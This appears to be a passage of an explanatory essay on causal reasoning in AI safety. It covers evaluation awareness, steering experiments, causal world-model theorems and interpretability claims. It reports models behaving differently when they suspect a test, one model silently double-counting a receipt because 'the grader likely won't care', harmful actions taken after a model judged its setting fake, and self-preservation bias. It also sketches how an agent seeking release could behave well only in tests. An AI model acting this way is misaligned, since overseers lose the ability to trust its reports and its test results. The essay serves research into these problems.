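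Heidari and colleagues then compared the internal score with the judge's score prompt by prompt. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the six models its highest value was lower than that for a random direction. Either the models register tests without this appearing in their output, or the direction picks up something other than suspicion. The second possibility is hard to exclude because benchmark questions also differ from everyday messages in subject and style.

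A similar contrast appears in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the developer's published account of how it tested the model. The AI Security Institute reports there that Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs of its main evaluation. But when the Institute asked the model to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions, it was right 95% of the time. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not notice it unprompted. Opus 5 rarely continued an attempt to sabotage safety research (2 of 1,482 samples), but the Institute says it can't be confident that this represents behaviour in deployment.

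The Institute also found that all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its sabotage evaluations from deployment data when prompted. It thinks this is partly because the evaluations involve higher stakes than ordinary work. The type of scenario and the suspicion it arouses are therefore hard to separate in real tests, much as they are in the invented ones, and a developer who wants to study serious misconduct can't easily lower the stakes to those of ordinary work.

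Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion with a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions. In one task, an early version of Opus 5 audited expenses under instructions that didn't mention a grader. The model noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice, and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At that point, the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care". The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap.

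This example counts against relying on written reasoning alone, but it doesn't show how common such cases are, because Anthropic mostly applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, argues that monitoring written reasoning misses anything that doesn't appear in the text, and that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness.

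### Experiments that change the suspicion

Observing suspicion more carefully doesn't settle what effect it has, so some researchers try to change the suspicion directly. In activation steering, they add or remove a direction in a model's activations while it writes. Removing the direction associated with tests is an attempt at do(Suspicion = no).

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that suppression led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*), particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model would cooperate with misuse more readily in deployment than in tests.

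It also offered a rival explanation. Assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same for real attempts. Suppression would then disable a safeguard that works in deployment, and the increase in misconduct would not show how much better the model behaves in tests than in deployment. Mowshowitz remarks that this shouldn't be very hard to test. For instance, one could check whether real attempts at misuse activate the same direction.

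He also reports that steering reduced the awareness Opus 4.6 voiced but often had little effect on its unvoiced awareness. Under the unspoken-suspicion model, such an experiment would leave the misconduct rate at 6%. A developer might take this as proof that suspicion doesn't affect misconduct, even though removing the unspoken suspicion would have raised the rate to 10%.

Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on newer models. Suppression made the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview slightly worse, and it increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) describes the effects of evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders on behaviour as apparently "only modest". Anthropic reports much the same for Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model voiced awareness significantly more often than its predecessors. Voiced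 suspicion can evidently become more common without a matching change in behaviour. One would expect this if the common-cause model were roughly right, but also if most of the suspicion had gone unspoken before.

Adding suspicion can be more informative than removing it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of both kinds on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, a model that showed a self-preservation bias in 56.7% of cases:

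| Steering | Rate of self-preservation bias | Answers with words such as "test" or "evaluated" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 0.8% |
| Suppressing awareness | Nearly unchanged | Not a telling measure when the starting rate is 0.8% |
| Inducing awareness | 39.9% | 5.2% |

If the model had little suspicion to begin with, suppressing it would have had little effect. On that reading, suspicion can reduce the bias but didn't hide much of it in the original tests. The size of the reduction is puzzling, though, because the rate fell by 16.8 percentage points while only 5.2% of the answers contained any of the telltale words. Most of the fall must have come from answers that never mentioned a test. Either the steering created suspicion that the model didn't express, or it reduced the bias in some other way.

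### When the intervention changes something else

Steering may change more than the one variable that a true intervention would set:

```
  Steering ----> Suspicion ------------> Misconduct
      |                                      ^
      +--------> Recognition of misuse ------+
```

In the invented example, suppose that the common-cause model is right and suspicion does nothing. Suppose also that suppressing it makes the model a little less careful in general, so that every kind of misconduct becomes 40% more common. The overall rate then rises from 6% to 8.4%, exactly as the suspicion model predicts. The developer can tell the difference only if she reports the two types of scenario separately:

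| Rate after suppression | Artificial scenarios | Natural scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion was restraining the model | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Suppression made the model less careful | 2.8% | 14% | 8.4% |

She could also remove some unrelated direction of the same size, to see how much harm steering does by itself.

When Heidari and colleagues pushed their models towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, the models talked more about being evaluated. The average score for such talk, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by about 0.7 in one version of the Olmo3 model and 0.2 in a larger one. There is also good reason to expect side effects, because strong steering could degrade a model's answers overall, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned nothing. The experiment measured what the models said about being evaluated, not whether they misbehaved, so it supports the arrow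 from the internal direction to the remarks but not the one from suspicion to misconduct.

It is also unclear what a direction represents. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes steering the model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Both raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Models trained to be more sycophantic also appeared better at noticing signs of a test. Eagerness to please might be a common cause of a model noticing tests and behaving as its testers seem to expect. Suppressing suspicion in such a model would leave the eagerness in place, and the model might still try to please its users.

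### Suspicion can make conduct worse

Suspecting that a situation is fake may restrain a model, but it may also lead the model to decide that nothing it does there can hurt anyone. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) includes a measure of seriously harmful actions that a model takes after concluding that its setting isn't real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to take such actions than the earlier Mythos 5.

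Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.1's activations include both patterns. In some flagged transcripts, the model internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning it, and behaved well. In others, it represented the environment as fake and as containing a deliberate opening for an unauthorised action, and it took the action anyway. Anthropic doesn't regard these findings as signs of serious misalignment.

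A small average effect could therefore result from larger effects in opposite directions. If suspicion lowered misconduct by four percentage points in half of a developer's scenarios and raised it by four in the other half, suppressing suspicion in all of them would leave the overall misconduct rate unchanged. The developer might then report that suspicion had no effect, even though it changed the rate in every scenario. "Modest" results from a broad set of tests could arise in this way. A breakdown by scenario would be more useful than another overall average.

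### A test as a Newcomb-like problem

Developers use a system's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in deployment, then decide whether to release it based on that prediction. The system's later behaviour in deployment is evidence about the release decision but doesn't cause it. This is a Newcomb-like problem, with the developer as predictor and release in place of the million dollars.

Anthropic's automated audits score "causal decision-theory adherence", the degree to which a model considers only the direct causal effects of its actions where other decision theories might apply. The score appears alongside voiced evaluation awareness, and the Mythos 5.1 card lists both among the factors Anthropic believed might shift its assessment. The comparison that follows illustrates why the two might belong together, but it isn't Anthropic's argument.

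Imagine an agent that wants its developers to release it and would also gain something from an act they forbid. (An agent that wanted only what its developers wanted would have no reason to treat tests and deployment differently.) Its decision rule affects what it does in both:

```
             Decision rule
              /         \
             v           v
       Act in test    Act in deployment
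             |           |
             v           |
          Release        |
              \         /
               v       v
            Agent's utility
```

If the agent is sure that it is in a test, CDT and FDT agree that its act affects its release. If it is unsure, a CDT agent gives some weight to the possibility that it is in a test and that good conduct will cause its release. It may therefore behave well, much as Neal's chooser takes one box because she may be the simulation. Its choice depends on how likely a test is, how much it would gain from the forbidden act, and whether it cares what happens to the released system. An FDT agent chooses its response for every instance of the situation, including any test, so it counts the effect on release even if it is fairly confident that it has already been released.

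The two theories differ most when the agent is sure that it is in deployment. A CDT agent treats its release as settled and considers only what its act will now cause, as a two-boxer treats the contents of the boxes as settled. An FDT agent asks whether the developers' forecast depended on how it would respond to this situation. If it did, the agent refrains, as it would leave the $1,000 in the transparent problem. If the developers relied only on the good record of earlier models, they were statistical predictors, and the FDT agent sees no more reason to refrain than the CDT agent does.

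| What the agent believes | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test | Its act affects release | Its act affects release |
| This may be either | Its act affects release if this is a test | Its rule affects release and the act in deployment together |
| This is deployment | Release is settled | Release depended on its rule if the forecast did |

Suppression experiments are relevant to the bottom row because they are meant to show what a system does when it doesn't think it is being tested. If an experiment removed all suspicion and changed nothing else, both the CDT agent and the FDT agent would act as they do in deployment, so the developers' forecast would be accurate for either one. But the experiment would give only the FDT agent a reason to behave well in deployment, since only that agent treats the forecast as having depended on its present rule.

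The experiments on cooperation between copies suggest that actual models may not fit either column. A developer would learn more about such models by measuring how they behave when they suspect a test and when they don't, separately for each type of scenario, than by working out which decision theory they endorse.

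## Does AI safety discussion neglect causal models?

Some researchers think that people working on AI safety too seldom write down rival causal models. *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025), a post on LessWrong, argues that the case for causality research is "under-stated" in the field and lists twelve arguments for such research. One reader strongly agreed, writing that people who discuss how language models will behave in new conditions often forget that any guarantee must assume something about how the new conditions relate to the old ones. The reader added that the popularity of LDT and Newcomb-like problems affects how people on LessWrong discuss causality, but didn't say how.

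Several of the twelve arguments are little more than suggestions for research. The arguments with the clearest mechanisms concern behaviour under changed conditions, checking an AI system's plans, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model.

### Behaviour under changed conditions

A system may do well in training and fail when its surroundings change. The post proposes treating such a change as an intervention on the process that produces the data. Someone with a causal model of the old surroundings can then work out what to expect in the new ones.

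In an invented example, a program decides which patients to treat for an infection. In its records, half the patients are infected, and 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a rash. Two graphs fit these records equally well:

```
  Infection ----> Rash            Rash ----> Infection
```

The infection might cause the rash, or the rash might break the skin and let the infection in. Every patient now starts using a cream that prevents rashes. Treating an infected patient has a utility of 7, and treating anyone else has a utility of −3.

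| | Infection causes rash | Rash causes infection |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate in the records | 50% | 50% |
| Infection rate when everyone uses the cream | 50% | 10% |
| Average value of treating a patient who uses the cream | 2 | −2 |
| Best decision | Treat | Don't treat |

More records of the same kind wouldn't help the program choose. If it still makes the right decision about patients who use the cream, an observer can infer the direction of the causal arrow from that decision.

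Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a formal version of this observation in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Suppose an agent makes the best decision after each of a large set of changes to its environment. Then, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences its utility.

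Their proof recovers the probabilities by mixing changes and finding where the best decision switches. Suppose a drug has cured a random fraction m of the infected patients who use the cream. If infection causes the rash, the infection rate is now 0.5 × (1 − m). Treatment breaks even at an infection rate of 30%, so the program should stop treating when m passes 0.4. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees the program stop treating at m = 0.4 can calculate that the infection rate without the drug was 0.3 / (1 − 0.4), or 50%.

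*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the intuition. To keep its utility high despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the immediate causes of its utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

### What the theorem assumes

The set of changes is very large. It includes all mixtures of "local" interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. These interventions can affect anything in the environment, including things the agent can't observe. The agent is told which change has occurred, which makes its task easier, so the theorem also applies to agents that cope without being told.

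The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses, and only tasks in which the best policy depends on what the environment is like. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one in which a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents with limited regret, which is the gap between an agent's expected utility and the best possible. The reconstructed probabilities are then slightly wrong, with an error that grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and the reconstructed graph may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low after such changes.

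Here, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model. The agent doesn't have to use anything like a graph when it decides.

The theorem implies that training on some kinds of data cannot produce some kinds of robustness. If the records can't distinguish the two graphs, no training method can guarantee good decisions about the cream without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem. More data from changed conditions may solve it. For instance, if rashes become more common after an outbreak of the infection, that supports the graph in which infection causes the rash.

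This supports the reader's point about guarantees, but it less clearly shows that safety researchers should draw more graphs. Varied enough training may give a system causal knowledge that nobody designed into it. An observer would need the system's policy for all the changes in the theorem to recover that knowledge, but a safety tester usually worries about changes she hasn't tried. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) addresses her problem more directly. It assumes that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has yet observed it. These bounds give the tester a range of possible behaviour, which behavioural data alone can narrow only to a certain point.

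### Later theorems

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves around an industrial plant.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They show that an agent able to achieve many goals with several steps must have learned how likely each act is to lead from one state to another. One can extract these probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, for example that at most k of n attempts will succeed or that more than k will. The value of k at which it changes its choice shows how likely it takes success to be. If the true probability is P, the agent can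 handle goals of up to n steps, and its failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ, the error in the extracted probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent handles goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 10%, its estimate of the probability of an event is off by at most about 0.075 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A competent agent could therefore be badly wrong about rare events, including the rare accidents that safety researchers worry about most. An agent that pursues only immediate goals needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

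Richens and colleagues also find that an agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. An agent can plan just as well without knowing which of two simultaneous features of its surroundings causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with either one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good average performance instead of good performance on every goal. It also proves that even an optimal agent's choices needn't reveal what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

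If two drugs each cure half of all patients, the same patients may respond to both, or each drug may cure exactly the patients the other fails. An agent can know both cure rates without knowing which of these is true. If a patient died after taking one drug, the other would have saved her only in the second case. Richens and Everitt hoped that the causal models in capable agents could support formal definitions of harm, intent and deception. Nayebi's result suggests that an agent may lack the information to apply such a definition if it compares what happened to someone with what would otherwise have happened to her.

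### Checking a plan

The post also suggests using causal models to get a second opinion on an AI system's proposed plan. Finding the best plan may be very hard, but estimating the effects of a given plan is a standard problem in causal inference. The checker treats the plan as an intervention on the decision.

For example, suppose a hospital's patients are evenly divided between two wards. Recovery rates are 90% in the new ward and 70% in the old one, so an AI system proposes moving everyone to the new ward. The checker knows that doctors send milder cases there. Mild cases recover 95% of the time and severe cases 45%, in either ward, and 90% of the new ward's patients are mild cases, compared with half of the old ward's. Across the hospital, 70% of cases are mild, so if everyone moved, the recovery rate would be:

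0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%

The hospital already has an 80% recovery rate, so the move would achieve nothing. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends this kind of check to multi-step plans. It represents a stated change in the environment as an intervention and evaluates the plan after that intervention.

A second opinion is useful only if the checker's model is good. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may become competent in areas people can't yet model, and suggest extracting a model from the capable system. That would give the checker more knowledge, but the second opinion would no longer be independent, because the extracted model would contain the system's mistakes.

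### Interpretability claims

When researchers say that a part of a network produces some behaviour, they are making a causal claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that such claims often go beyond the evidence for them. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals, and apply it to a model's refusal of harmful requests:

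| What researchers do | What they may conclude | What they may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Predict refusals from a layer's activations | The layer carries information about refusal | The layer produces refusal |
| Replace the activations and count refusals | Changing the layer changes refusal in the conditions tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, and will work against new tricks |
| Establish what change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | That change would have worked on that prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

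It is easy to make a mistake with the first row, because an earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the activations and the refusals. Joshi and colleagues also mention automatic descriptions of what a network's features represent, which can score well even when the features come from random structure.

Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, lets researchers test a detailed claim about how a neural network solves a task. They write the claim as a simple causal model and match each of its variables to some of the network's activations. Then they run the network on one input while replacing those activations with the values they take for another input. If the match is right, the network's output should change as the causal model predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of input pairs for which this prediction is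 correct.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method to study how Llama, a language model from Meta, reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months of the year. To find the month six months after August, a model might count around a cycle of twelve, or it might add 8 and 6 to get 14 and convert the result to February. The paper concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition.

A hypothetical test shows how swapping activations can help distinguish a model that adds from one that counts around a cycle. For the question "five months after March", the sum is 8. If researchers replace another question's entire sum, 14, with this 8, both hypotheses predict the answer "August", so the swap doesn't distinguish them. If they replace only the tens digit, changing 14 to 04, the addition hypothesis predicts "April". A model that counted around a cycle would have no tens digit to replace.

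Researchers rarely know in advance which activations to swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* keeps the network fixed and searches for the part of its activations where swaps best reproduce the simple model's answers. A flexible enough search might find a match even for a wrong hypothesis, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites work by Sutter and colleagues showing that a successful test establishes less under some ways of matching. A single accuracy figure can also hide inputs for which the hypothesis fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore groups inputs by whether their activations can replace one another.

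Month arithmetic is also easier to study because people already know several ways to do it. Nobody has a comparably short list of the ways a model might deceive its users, so it is harder to know which simple models of deception to test.

### What can go wrong with a graph

The two graphs of the infection fit the same records, just as two of the developer's models fit every cell of her table of test results. An analyst who draws only one graph may not notice that she has made an assumption. This problem is worse for FDT's logical arrows, because nobody has yet found a way to test them.

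A graph can also leave out an important variable. If the hospital doesn't record how ill its patients are, the checker might draw one arrow from ward to recovery and predict that 90% of patients will recover after the move. The checker would then be repeating the AI system's mistake, with a diagram and a formula that seem to support it.

The figure of 90% is also much too precise. Without knowing why patients ended up in each ward, the checker can conclude only that the half already in the new ward would still recover at a rate of 90%, while anywhere from none to all of the others might recover. The overall rate after the move would therefore be between 45% and 95%, and reporting this range would be more useful than reporting 90%.

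Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to separate variables that always change together in their data. If every change in a text's sentiment also changes its topic, researchers can't identify a feature for sentiment alone. They need examples in which one changes and the other doesn't, and they may not know that such examples are missing.

### Two kinds of sceptic

Some experts on causal models doubt that their use in decision theory matters for AI safety. In *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, IlyaShpitser recalls giving a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on solving Newcomb-like problems with causal graphs. He now doesn't think "any of this stuff" is interesting or relevant to AI safety, and would worry about climate change, pandemics and fascism instead. He adds that a large literature on robustness and algorithmic fairness uses causal ideas.

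Another commenter asked why he had given the talk in that case, and what exactly he found irrelevant. He probably meant the graphs of Newcomb's problem. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about robustness, and fairness is a standard application of causal influence diagrams. IlyaShpitser has also recommended technical papers on causal effects to Tom Everitt, who thought one of them looked quite relevant to his own work. His disagreement with the 2025 post may therefore be less about causal models than about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

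Other commenters on LessWrong question whether causality is fundamental. One commenter imagines a universe of cells, where a rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours'. A reasoner could assign a probability to every possible history, discard the histories that break the rule, and condition on what she knows about the starting state. It seems ordinary probability would then answer all her questions, and a causal model would only be a compact way to store the probabilities.

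An opponent replied that compactness can't be the point. If a causes b and b causes c, reversing the arrows gives a chain that is just as compact and fits the same observations. The opponent granted that someone describing the whole universe at once has no use for interventions, because nothing outside it can intervene. But an agent inside the universe who acts on her surroundings needs to know the direction of the arrows.

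A related view is that causality should follow from an agent's correct model of herself. If she understood how her own choices come about, she might be able to tell from probabilities alone which correlations would survive if she chose differently. The people who suggested this on LessWrong said they couldn't make it precise. The tickle defence relies on self-knowledge in a similar way. Nayebi mentions philosophical work from 2026 by Herrmann and colleagues that explores reducing reasoning about interventions to probabilities over a richer set of variables. An agent with a complete model of herself would also face the problem of the missing logical counterfactuals.

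Richens and Everitt's theorem gives this camp some support, because it implies that any sufficiently robust agent will have causal knowledge, whatever its designers intended. Safety researchers may still need causal models of their own, because to predict the agent they have to reason about it from outside, usually with far less data than the agent had.

### Has Newcomb's problem changed how people talk about causes?

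People who think that CDT gives the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem might come to distrust causal reasoning in general, and so neglect causal models. That would be a mistake, because FDT also relies on interventions, and using a causal model of a hospital or a neural network doesn't commit anyone to two-boxing.

They might also use the word "causal" more loosely. In statistics, an arrow in a causal graph implies that changing one variable in an experiment would change the other. The term means something different once arrows can also stand for logical dependence. In at least one clear instance, this confused a reader. A participant in an old LessWrong discussion, who knew the statistical literature, complained that they no longer understood what sort of graph Yudkowsky's paper on Newcomb's problem contained, or how it justified any conclusions.

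In an example of a third effect, another participant in the same discussion asked why decision theorists should care about causality if their theories can handle logical relations in general and causal relations are just a special case. Someone who thought this would have little reason to study causal inference.

These exchanges show that the effects are possible, but not that they are common. Newcomb-like problems might also have the opposite effect, because they have introduced many of the forum's readers to Pearl's interventions. Only such testimony seems to support the reader's claim.

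### Is there any measure of neglect?

Nobody appears to have counted the AI safety papers that use causal models or surveyed researchers about such models. The claim of neglect rests on the impressions of people who mostly work on causal models themselves. The 2025 post, for example, draws partly on its author's own research and acknowledges discussions with Richens and Everitt. Specialists know the subject best, but most also want it to get more attention, which may bias their impressions.

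Plenty of evidence shows that the field uses causal models. The Causal Incentives group's *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023) covers topics including fairness, manipulation and human control, and the group has members at several universities. Google DeepMind employs Richens and Everitt. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with and without explicit causal structure. This doesn't settle whether causal models get enough attention, because the whole field has also grown.

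Whether AI safety discussion neglects causal models depends heavily on what counts as causal modelling. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, this research "relies on causal reasoning". Researchers remove a component to see whether a behaviour depends on it, or activate it alone to see whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. If these experiments count, a major part of safety research already depends on causal modelling, but the share is probably much smaller if only papers with an explicit graph count.

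There is better support for the narrower complaint that some interpretability researchers draw causal conclusions from evidence of association. Joshi and colleagues give specific examples, though they also credit the interpretability community with noticing many of these problems itself. They chose the examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is. Someone could estimate this by taking a random sample of safety papers, selecting those that make causal claims, and checking how many report an intervention on the supposed cause or state the causal assumptions their claims require.
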